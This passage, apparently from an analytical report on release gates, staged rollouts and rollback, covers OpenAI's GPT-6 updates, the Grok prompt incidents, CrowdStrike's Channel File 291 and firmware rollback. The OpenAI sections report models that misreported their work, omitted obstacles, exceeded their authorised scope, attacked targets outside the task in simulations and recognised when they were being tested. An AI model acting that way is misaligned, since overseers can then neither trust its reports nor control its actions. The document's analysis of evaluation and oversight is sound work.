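- sometimes let volunteers try an update before its release;
- improve its offline tests, its A/B tests and its checks on whether models follow its published principles;
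- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest to check, and there is good evidence that OpenAI is keeping it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for small updates, including two for changes to its GPT-6 models in October 2026, one of which covers the GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October. By contrast, OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance.

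There is also some evidence that the company now tests for the problems it listed. The system card (safety report) for GPT-5 in August 2025 included a sycophancy test, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, has sections on hallucination and deception. But including a problem in a report doesn't prove that a bad result would block a launch. The Luna update shipped despite making more factual errors than the version before it. OpenAI may have decided that the new error rate was still tolerable, or that shorter and less flattering answers justified the extra errors. Either judgement would be defensible, but customers can't tell whether OpenAI had a generous limit on factual errors that would block a release or only tracked them.

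OpenAI's promise to give testers more weight is the hardest to verify because it concerns arguments inside the company. The best evidence on whether OpenAI will block a release came in September 2026, when it held back a far more important one because of how the model behaved.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what a user had authorised and on how it told users about the work it had done.

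Honest reporting and staying within the authorised task matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's files. An agent asked to tidy one folder might also delete files from another. If it then reports that it only tidied the folder, the user has no reason to look for the damage. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

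The update was better than its predecessor in other ways. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the update had largely overcome "laziness", a tendency to leave work unfinished. The two results may be connected, since training a model to finish difficult tasks can make it more likely to exceed its permissions when it gets stuck, but OpenAI hasn't established this publicly. A gate that averaged the measures might have released the model because the gain offset the losses.

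OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference and on the same day that its rival Anthropic launched a new model. This timing suggests that the gate could stop a release with real commercial value. But the company was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in and reports that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that the reports did not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved in the government incidents. Even so, another incident after its release would have been very damaging, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

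Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's list of safety documents includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the September decision apparently did not cover every model in the 6.1 series.

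GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly fix the problem with honest reporting. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model and its smaller counterpart performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. However, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception" that appears to cover this.

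GPT-6.2 may have been worse than GPT-6 but still good enough to meet the threshold that GPT-6.1 had missed, or OpenAI may have lowered the threshold. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores and the threshold to tell which, and in September the company had given only a general description of the faults. The release also shows that a gate can lead a company to repair a model instead of blocking the release. OpenAI found that the new models were easier to trick than earlier ones, and it adjusted which risky requests they would refuse. thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem.

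### Grok's unreviewed changes

A release gate can only stop changes that go through it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes.

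xAI had already blamed an employee in February for changing Grok's prompt without approval. After the May incident, it promised to publish the prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours.

In July the faulty instructions came instead through the upstream code update, which restored discarded text. According to xAI's apology, they told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then repeated extremist views from users' posts. xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so a gate that tested only new weights would not have checked this update.

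The two incidents need different fixes. In May the gate covered the prompt, but an employee could bypass it because the review was a policy without technical enforcement. xAI could have made its servers reject any prompt whose hash two reviewers had not signed. That might not have helped in July, because the harmful text came from code that helped assemble the instructions. The prompt file would still pass the check if the code added the old lines afterwards. Publishing the prompt has the same limitation, since readers can't see text that another program adds later.

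To cover both cases, the company would have to test the complete instructions as the model receives them after any change. A test on a few hundred posts, mostly ordinary but some hostile, would probably have exposed either fault, because users noticed both within hours. The promised monitoring was too slow to replace such a test in July, when the faulty version ran for 16 hours.

Companies have reason to exempt prompts from the gate because changing a prompt is one of their fastest ways to respond to an emergency. OpenAI changed a prompt on a Sunday night to limit the harm from GPT-4o, long before it finished rolling back the update. A gate can allow for this with a short emergency procedure. For example, a second engineer could approve the change after a ten-minute test, and the full set of tests could run while the change is already live. Without such a procedure, everyone will learn to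 bypass the gate during the first real emergency.

### Where thresholds come from

It is fair to call most thresholds arbitrary. For example, nothing about writing software makes 95% the right threshold for database code. *Test Before You Deploy* acknowledges that its own thresholds were set by intuition, without statistical calibration. It also warns that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms, while lenient ones may hide serious regressions.

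A company can replace some of the intuition with arithmetic. Suppose its assistant writes 20,000 files a day and its staff can find and repair two bad ones. The company can then tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and it needs 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the new version meets this rate. If it can run only 3,000, it can still reject a clearly bad update and add a program that checks every file before anyone uses it. The limit of two bad files a day is still a judgement, but the staff can discuss and revise it.

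Engineers can also run the gate on the version already in use. If that version satisfies customers but fails the gate one time in three, the threshold is too strict or the test is too noisy. If the company also records every decision, after a few dozen updates it can see how many approved ones later caused trouble, though it will rarely learn whether an update it blocked would have been fine.

Even an arbitrary threshold is useful if the company sets it before seeing the results, because everyone can then see when it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy, so nobody had to justify releasing an update that was too sycophantic.

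### Developers as their own examiners

OpenAI trains its models, writes the tests, chooses the thresholds and decides whether to release. One risk is that its tests cover only the failures it already knows about. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it presented a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

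Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study with a very different result. AFP reports that GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in the institute's simulations significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

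Both results can be correct, because the tests used different situations. But someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model had stopped exceeding its limits. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that a model can improve on the tests that exposed a fault and still have the fault. He also called for independent oversight of release decisions.

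Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject its own safety group's advice and also has to keep up with competitors. California made a harsher accusation in a November 2026 lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as describing a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The GPT-6.1 decision is some evidence against that allegation. The GPT-4o decision is a less clear example of commercial pressure than it may seem, since OpenAI's staff apparently believed that a popular update was a good one.

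Outside evaluation is the usual answer to both worries. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- Apollo will send a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
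- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects could improve the evidence used in release decisions, but they give nobody outside OpenAI the power to block a release. thezvi objects that the evaluators have much less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised comparable access in September. He adds that none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. A second Transluce assessment, which both sides intend for early 2027, is the only planned project that would include information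 on how test results affect release decisions.

CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that in June 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI complied but warned that this level of government access should not become permanent. The arrangement was voluntary, whereas some medical devices legally need approval before they can be changed.

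A model that behaves better under test than in use can pass an honest independent evaluator's gate as easily as its developer's. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

### Gates run by the customer

Customers, who have no stake in the provider's launch date, can also run their own gates using the production contracts that *Test Before You Deploy* proposes. Such a gate works best when the provider lets customers stay on a fixed version while they test the next one. The customer runs its tests several times, records the exact model name and the date, and switches only if the update passes every category of test. If the update fails, the customer has until the provider retires the old version to change its prompts, repair its workflow or find another model.

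Many changes to a hosted model are made without a new name or announcement. The customer's gate can't stop these changes, because the new version is already answering the customer's requests. The best the customer can do is run the same tests every day and switch to a fallback when a test fails. The fallback should come from a different provider or run on the customer's own machines, since a fault in the serving stack can affect several of a provider's models at once, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

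Customers are under commercial pressure too, and a small company may have nobody to write the tests. It can start by testing the few outputs that would do serious damage if they changed, such as payments, passwords and files that other programs read. Running a few hundred prompts before each switch to a new model would catch frequent failures, but not rare ones.

People who talk to a chatbot directly have no such protection. Someone who asked ChatGPT for advice in the last week of April 2025 couldn't choose the previous version or test the new one, so they depended entirely on OpenAI's release gate.

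## Staged rollout and the faults it can catch

A company that still has doubts about an update after testing can install it on a small share of systems, watch what happens and continue only if nothing goes wrong. This staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can hurt, and it exposes the update to conditions that nobody thought to test.

### From employees to everyone

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, describes the usual order. The company's own staff use the update first. It then goes to a canary group, named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. After that, the company widens the release in steps, often called rings, and the update must run for a soak period in each ring before moving to the next. The guide adds that engineers may need an emergency stop that halts the rollout automatically.

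The first ring can be large. Microsoft releases its security software first to hundreds of thousands of employees and millions of internal devices, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint’s Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024).

Engineers have to look at the canary group separately, because its failures barely change the overall error rate. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which could have many causes. When engineers split the errors by version, they can easily see the new version's 20% failure rate.

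They also need a control group that runs the old version at the same time. If a thermostat maker compares the first cold week of autumn with the week before, it may blame a good update for failures the weather caused. If it picks both groups at random and compares them on the same days, the weather affects both equally.

For a chatbot, the company should assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. Google warns that a response from the canary (the new version) can change what the user sends next, and if the old version receives that next request, its results change too.

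The health measures have to reflect problems that users would notice, such as errors and slow responses. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measures. Processor use is usually a poor choice because it varies for harmless reasons, and operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore them. Engineers may also blame the update for errors that happened before it was installed if, for example, a canary test lasts 30 minutes but the error count covers the past hour.

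A comparison with the control group can also fail when both groups depend on the same servers. An update that overloads a shared database slows both versions, so the difference between them stays small. The rollout therefore needs fixed limits too, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

### What a 1% canary group can detect

Take a fleet of 8 million machines and a canary group of 1%, or 80,000. If the update crashes every machine when it starts, the company damages 80,000 machines instead of 8 million. For a fault that occurs at random, $r$ times per device-day, the chance of seeing it at least once in $t$ days is

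$$P = 1 - e^{-80{,}000\,r\,t}.$$

| Fault occurs once in | Chance of seeing it in one day | Chance in three days | Cases a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 device-days | More than 99.9% | Almost 100% | 800 |
| 100,000 device-days | 55% | 91% | 80 |
| 1,000,000 device-days | 8% | 21% | 8 |

A fault can occur in the canary group and still go unnoticed among unrelated crashes. If machines crash for other reasons once in 1,000 device-days, the canary group has about 240 such crashes in three days, give or take 15, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 device-days adds only two or three. Widening the release to 10% for a week doesn't solve the problem, because the fault adds 56 crashes to about 5,600, a number that varies by about 75. Engineers could still find the fault by grouping crash reports by cause, since a kind of crash that occurs only on the new version is noticeable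 even in small numbers.

Companies therefore look for different faults at different stages. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a canary phase of a few hours to a day, which can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes. Subtle effects can be detected only in the later stages, at 10% and 50% of users.

There is little published evidence of how many incidents staged rollout prevents. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns services that run on servers, where redirecting traffic away from a bad version is much easier than repairing a thermostat in somebody's home.

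### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Engineers check a rollout's results repeatedly so they can stop a bad update as soon as possible. But an ordinary statistical test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if they use it once, at a time fixed in advance. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first alarm, the chance of halting a harmless update rises to about 14%.

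The simplest correction is to make each look stricter than the last. If the engineers want a total false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, they can use the threshold

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}$$

at look number $k$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the first look requires a p-value below 2.5%, the second below 0.83% and the third below 0.42%. These thresholds never add up to more than 5%, however often the engineers look. The price is that a late look needs very strong evidence.

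Statisticians have developed less wasteful methods. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents one for Netflix. For each version, the test estimates the full distribution of a measure such as how long a film takes to start. It puts a margin of error around each estimate, wide enough to hold at every moment of the rollout, and raises an alarm when the margins stop overlapping at any point in the distribution. The test can therefore detect when a few people with slow connections wait far longer, even if the average stays the same.

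Repeatedly applying a standard statistical test during a rollout increases the risk of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 rollouts of two identical versions, testing after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000. Two standard tests gave 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test gave none. This suggests that the sequential test is conservative and would take longer to detect a small regression.

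In practice, the test was fast enough to catch large faults. In one Netflix rollout, it detected slower playback starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The company chose to publish these two successes, so they don't show how often the test misses a fault.

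Some faults take time to appear. A program with a memory leak keeps claiming memory without releasing it, and crashes when none is left. Some devices crash within minutes and others after hours, and devices that joined the rollout recently have had little time to fail. To account for this, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, estimate how many of the devices enrolled so far would have crashed by now if all of them had been running the new version. When half the devices get each version, the estimate is twice the number of crashes in the new version's group. They applied this method to a real canary test and detected an increase in memory crashes almost immediately.

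By design, the method does not predict later failures. In the researchers' simulated example, one version looks better at first and ends up worse. Engineers can use a sequential test to determine when they have enough evidence to halt an update, but not how long to wait for a fault that hasn't appeared yet.

### Channel File 291

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without staging it. Its Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the machine.

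CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. It occasionally releases new program code, and it sends out detection content, called Rapid Response Content, whenever it wants the sensor to look for a new kind of attack. This content arrives in numbered channel files, and the company stresses that it is configuration data, not code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released that February, which could detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Each detection rule for these attacks had 21 fields. The sensor was supposed to compare each field with a value from the computer, but its code supplied only 20 values.

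Nothing in the build process checked that the two numbers matched. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the tests did not expose the missing value. On 5 March, the new rule type also passed a stress test, which used a rule designed to match anything.

CrowdStrike released its first rule of this type the same day and three more in April. All four worked as expected because they too had a wildcard in the last field.

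One of two new rules in July had a specific pattern for the 21st value instead. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checks channel files before release, approved the file because it relied on the definition, which listed 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike published the file at 04:09 UTC. When a sensor next applied the rule, it tried to read the 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. The company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after publishing it.

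CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons the company trusted the new rules: the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successful releases. None of these was evidence about the last field, because the stress test and the earlier releases never used it, and the validator relied on the same wrong number as the people who wrote the rules. Even if the four earlier releases had been relevant, their success would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

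CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor's program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content bypassed both the staging and the version choice, so customers who had stayed on an older sensor version still received the new channel file immediately, provided that version was 7.11 or later.

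The outage affected more than 8.5 million devices, according to Techstrong.it, and airlines cancelled 5,078 flights, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike’s 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online. This file had no staged rollout, so the case doesn't support the claim of a telecoms executive, quoted by VentureBeat, that the outage proves even a company with a staged rollout and fast rollback can't outpace such risks.

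A 1% canary group would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines and very probably revealed the fault within minutes, provided the monitoring could detect machines that had stopped reporting. A machine that crashes repeatedly may never send an error report, so a system that only counts error reports could miss the failure. Netflix's count of successful starts avoids this problem, and CrowdStrike could have used a similar measure, the share of sensors still online.

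### CrowdStrike's fixes

Some of the company's fixes address this fault. From 27 July, its build tools checked that the number of values matched the definition. Engineers also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific pattern in every field. Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the outage.

The remaining fixes should help with faults that nobody has anticipated. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule instead of only the first of each type, and sends rules to a canary group and then through widening rings. SecurityWeek reports that Adam Meyers, a senior executive, told a congressional subcommittee in September 2024 that this was already happening. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) says the sensor can now detect when a machine keeps crashing and switch it to a safe mode. Customers can also now set separate schedules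 for test and critical machines, or lock a system to a fixed version of the content.

The evidence that these fixes work is thin. The anniversary post lists what CrowdStrike built but gives no figures on results, such as how many faulty rules the early rings have stopped. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) includes a statement that CrowdStrike has met Microsoft's new standards for security vendors, but the statement comes from a CrowdStrike executive. Even several years without another outage would be weak evidence, because outages on this scale were already very rare. Counts of small failures caught in the first ring, which CrowdStrike must have, would be much more informative.

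### Faults that staging misses

The soak period has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. Suppose a company lets an update run for one day in the canary group, three days in the next ring and seven in the one after that. When everybody else receives it, the canary group has been running it for 11 days. Nest's thermostat fault took about two weeks to appear, so this schedule would have missed it. It would also have missed the malicious code in the SolarWinds updates, which lay dormant for up to two weeks.

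Staging would still have given Nest time to prepare a fix, if the company had kept watching the canary group after the rollout was complete. The canary thermostats would have started to fail on about day 14 and those in the last group on about day 25, so Nest would have had about 11 days before most customers lost their heating.

The employees and volunteers who receive an update first tend to have newer equipment than other users and to know more about it. Suppose 2% of the fleet is an old model on which the update fails once in 1,000 days. A random canary group of 80,000 would include 1,600 of these machines and have an 80% chance of showing the fault within a day. A group of employees and volunteers might include only 80 and have an 8% chance. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that Microsoft wants vendors to use rings partly to avoid "false assumptions"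 about location and hardware.

Choosing the group at random within each model and region solves most of this, but not for customers who can't tolerate a failure. A hospital, for example, has good reason to ask for updates last. If every hospital does so, the update will reach them all at once before anyone has tried it on hospital equipment. Hospitals could avoid this by volunteering a few non-critical machines for the early rings.

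A small group also can't reproduce the load of a full release. If an update makes each device contact the company's servers ten times as often, a 1% canary group raises traffic by only 9%, which the servers can probably handle. A full release raises it tenfold. Performance faults may appear only at busy times, so an update that passes its canary test overnight can fail the next morning.

Automatic halting works only for harm that somebody measures. A thermostat that keeps a bedroom two degrees too cold reports no error, and neither does a security product that has stopped detecting an attack. Anthropic released its changes to a canary group in 2025, but three serving bugs still reached customers.

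Harm from a chatbot's answers is especially hard to detect because the person harmed may be pleased with the answer. Adding users to OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update would only have measured its popularity more precisely. Someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may become ill weeks later, and nothing in the company's logs connects the illness to the update. The company could find such cases only by having reviewers read a sample of the new version's conversations, which raises privacy problems, or by asking users later what they did with the advice.

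### Soaking a security patch

While a security update is being tested in the early rings, every machine still waiting for it remains open to attack. Releasing the update can increase the danger, because attackers compare the patched program with the old one to find the flaw. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC warn that attackers can then target customers who haven't installed the patch. A company that wants more time for testing should therefore do the extra testing before the first public release if it can, unless attackers already know about the flaw.

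The cost of waiting can be estimated. Suppose the company with 8 million machines patches 1% of them on the first day, 10% from the second, 50% from the fourth and all of them from the eighth. The unpatched machines are exposed for a total of

$$8\text{ million} \times (0.99 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 2 + 0.50 \times 4) \approx 38 \text{ million device-days}.$$

If attackers break into one in 10,000 unpatched machines each day, staging allows about 3,800 extra break-ins, but it spares 7.92 million machines if the patch crashes every machine that installs it. If a break-in is as bad as a crash, staging is worthwhile when the chance of such a patch is above roughly 1 in 2,000. If attackers break into only one in a million unpatched machines each day, that threshold falls to 1 in 200,000.

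Companies can stage an update over hours instead of a week. Sending it to 1% of devices for an hour, then 10% for three hours, then the rest reduces the exposure to about 1.2 million device-days, or 3% of what it would be with a week of staging. A schedule that short would miss a slow memory leak, but it would catch a file like Channel File 291, which crashes machines almost immediately. Urgent updates may have to skip long soak periods, but the argument that they have to skip staging is weak, because even a few minutes in a canary group gives some protection against the worst kind of failure.

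Under the agencies' guide, vendors should consider how fast to roll out an urgent security fix compared with a routine update, and take account of their customers' tolerance for risk as well as their own. The guide doesn't prescribe a speed. This is reasonable, since a flaw that attackers are already using calls for a different schedule from one that nobody has exploited, but it also means that a vendor could follow the guide with almost any schedule.

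Microsoft releases Defender updates at two speeds. It tests monthly software and driver updates for weeks before sending them through the rings. Detection content goes out up to several times a day, which Weber says is too often for the same process. Microsoft still sends it to internal devices and early-access customers first, but more quickly. To limit the damage from a mistake, Microsoft allows detection content to change only the parts of Defender that run outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the machine. Customers can also choose to install this content less often on critical servers.

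Microsoft has since required other security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results. In June 2025, it announced a preview of tools that would let their products run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike supports the project but says kernel access is still critical because attackers also operate in the kernel. It says it will move functions out of the kernel only when doing so doesn't weaken its protection.

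Moving detection content out of the kernel makes crashes less likely, but it doesn't prevent every serious failure. The antivirus software at the Rhode Island hospital caused damage by treating a critical Windows file as malicious, and a program outside the kernel could make the same mistake. Vendors still need to watch for false detections in the early rings. Customers who lock their systems to an old version of the content avoid new false detections, but their software won't recognise attacks discovered after that version.

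## Rollback and when it fails

If a fault gets past every test and deployment ring, the company has to repair the systems that installed the update. The quickest repair is often a rollback, which returns them to an earlier version known to work. Some devices can do this by themselves if they have kept the old version and detect the fault in time.

### Two slots and a trial boot

A device with two firmware slots runs from one and writes the update to the other. ENISA's thermostat works this way, and so do many Android phones. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, a phone keeps three labels for each slot. "Bootable" means that the slot holds a complete system, "active" means that the phone will start from it next time, and "successful" means that the system in it has already started properly. An update then takes six steps:

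1. The phone labels its current slot successful and the idle slot unbootable, because the idle slot will soon contain half-written data.
2. It writes the new system to the idle slot, reads everything back and compares it with the expected hash.
3. If the update includes a post-installation program, the phone runs it while still using the old system. If the program reports an error, the update fails.
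4. The phone makes the new slot active and restarts from it.
5. A small program checks that the new system's data is undamaged and labels the slot successful.
6. If the new system still hasn't earned that label after several attempts to start, the bootloader labels it unbootable and goes back to the old slot.

The check in step 5 begins before Android's main services start, so that they can't make changes that would prevent a safe return to the old system.

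Smaller devices often use MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for the simple chips found in products such as thermostats. It normally runs firmware from only one of its two slots, so it installs an update by swapping their contents. MCUboot's *Bootloader* describes a "test" swap, after which the new firmware has to mark itself as OK. If it doesn't, MCUboot swaps the old firmware back at the next reset. If the power fails halfway through a swap, MCUboot uses records in the device's memory to locate each piece and finish the swap.

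MCUboot can restore the old version only when the device resets. Firmware that crashes usually causes a reset, but firmware that freezes may not. Engineers therefore add a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the device unless the firmware keeps restarting the countdown. If the new firmware freezes before it is confirmed, the watchdog resets the device and MCUboot restores the old version.

Manufacturers can also do without this protection. They can make the first swap permanent, so that MCUboot never reverts to the old firmware, or they can have MCUboot copy the new firmware over the old. Overwriting is simpler to build, but it leaves no old version to return to.

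### What the self-test counts as success

A trial boot catches only the faults that the self-test looks for, and MCUboot leaves the choice of test to the manufacturer. If a thermostat's test checks only that the device has started and can read the temperature, the device will confirm firmware with a slow fault like Nest's.

Android deliberately sets a low standard for a successful slot, which should be able to boot, run and update itself. When a phone begins an update, it marks its current slot successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the maker can send new software to fix that. The rule is sensible, since the phone is about to overwrite its other slot and must not fall back to it. But it means that an update can be marked successful even when the owner can't open any apps.

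A stricter test can reject good updates. Suppose the thermostat confirms new firmware only after it has contacted the maker's server. If the server fails on the day of the release, every thermostat that restarts before the server recovers will go back to the old version.

A longer trial has a similar problem, because MCUboot treats any reset before confirmation as a failure. If a device loses power once in 100 days on average, a trial of one hour will almost never reject a good update. A trial of 14 days, long enough to catch a fault like Nest's, would reject

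$$1 - e^{-14/100} \approx 13\%$$

of them. Manufacturers could allow several restarts, as Android does. They could also confirm the update early but leave the old version in the idle slot, so that the device can switch back weeks later. That works until the next update overwrites the slot, or until the device's protection against old software gets in the way.

### Anti-rollback counters

Attackers like old versions too. The Android Open Source Project describes an attacker who has taken control of a phone, but only until it restarts. The attacker installs an older version of Android with a known flaw, restarts the phone and uses that flaw to gain permanent control. To prevent this, the device keeps a counter in protected memory and refuses any firmware whose own counter is lower:

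$$\text{accept only if } c_{\text{firmware}} \ge c_{\text{device}}.$$

This rule can also block the last version that worked. Say the thermostat's firmware 1.0.0, which has the input flaw, carries counter 1, and the repaired version 1.1.0 carries counter 2. The thermostat installs 1.1.0, confirms it and raises its own counter to 2. Two weeks later, the batteries start to drain. Version 1.0.0 is still in the other slot and would heat the house, but the thermostat won't run it because its counter is lower than 2.

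Part of the solution is to raise the counter only after the new firmware has passed its health checks, as ENISA's thermostat does. If the thermostat raised the counter earlier and a check then failed, the new version would not work and the old one would be blocked from running.

Raising the counter at the right time is difficult. Altenbach's *boot*, a correction to MCUboot's code, describes a bug that appeared when an update was interrupted and then resumed. MCUboot treated the resumed update as an ordinary start and raised the counter at once, before anyone had confirmed the new firmware, which made rollback impossible. Testing rollback after a normal update would not have found this bug, because the test also had to cut the power partway through the update.

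The counter can also run out, because some devices have room for only a limited number of increases. Hadasz's *bootutil*, another correction to MCUboot, addresses devices that detected this only after permanently installing the new firmware. The firmware then couldn't start because the attempt to raise the counter failed. MCUboot now checks that the counter has room for another increase before the swap.

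Waiting for confirmation before raising the counter doesn't help with faults that appear afterwards. For those, it is better to raise the counter rarely. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, the documentation for a security system for small chips, recommends keeping the counter separate from the version number and increasing it only when a release fixes a security flaw. If versions 1.1.0, 1.2.0 and 1.3.0 all carry counter 2, a device can move freely among them.

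MCUboot can instead compare version numbers. Under the strict form of that rule, no downgrade is possible, according to Trusted Firmware's *Add downgrade prevention for swaps*. The manufacturer then has to release the old code again under a higher number, which devices will accept as new. Releasing an exact copy of 1.0.0 as 1.1.1 would restore working heating, but it would also bring back the input flaw in an update newly signed by the manufacturer. It would be safer to release the old code with only the security fix added. That is much easier if the manufacturer has kept the fix separate from other changes, as ENISA advises.

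No numbering scheme helps when the security fix itself causes the failure, for instance because a stricter input check rejects readings from a genuine sensor. Until the manufacturer can write a better fix, it has to choose between a device that works and one that is secure. ENISA allows for older versions "explicitly permitted through a controlled process", so the manufacturer could sign a temporary exception for one named version. Attackers could also use the exception while it lasted.

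### The Airbus A320 reversion

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reposted on a blog as Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The pitch-down probably began as control passed between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

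The plane had the newest ELAC software, version L104. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, Airbus found that going back to the previous version, L103+, would eliminate the risk. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to do so, and regulators in Europe and the United States made it compulsory before each affected plane's next flight with passengers. The reason, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current order from the EU's aviation safety agency, is that the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevators farther than the aircraft's structure could withstand.

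On 1 December, Airbus (2025) said that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The number that actually had L104 was probably below 6,000. TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* reports that several airlines lowered their estimates over the weekend as engineers worked out which planes had which version. Airbus didn't have a fully up-to-date record of the versions installed, and its first alert didn't list the affected planes' serial numbers.

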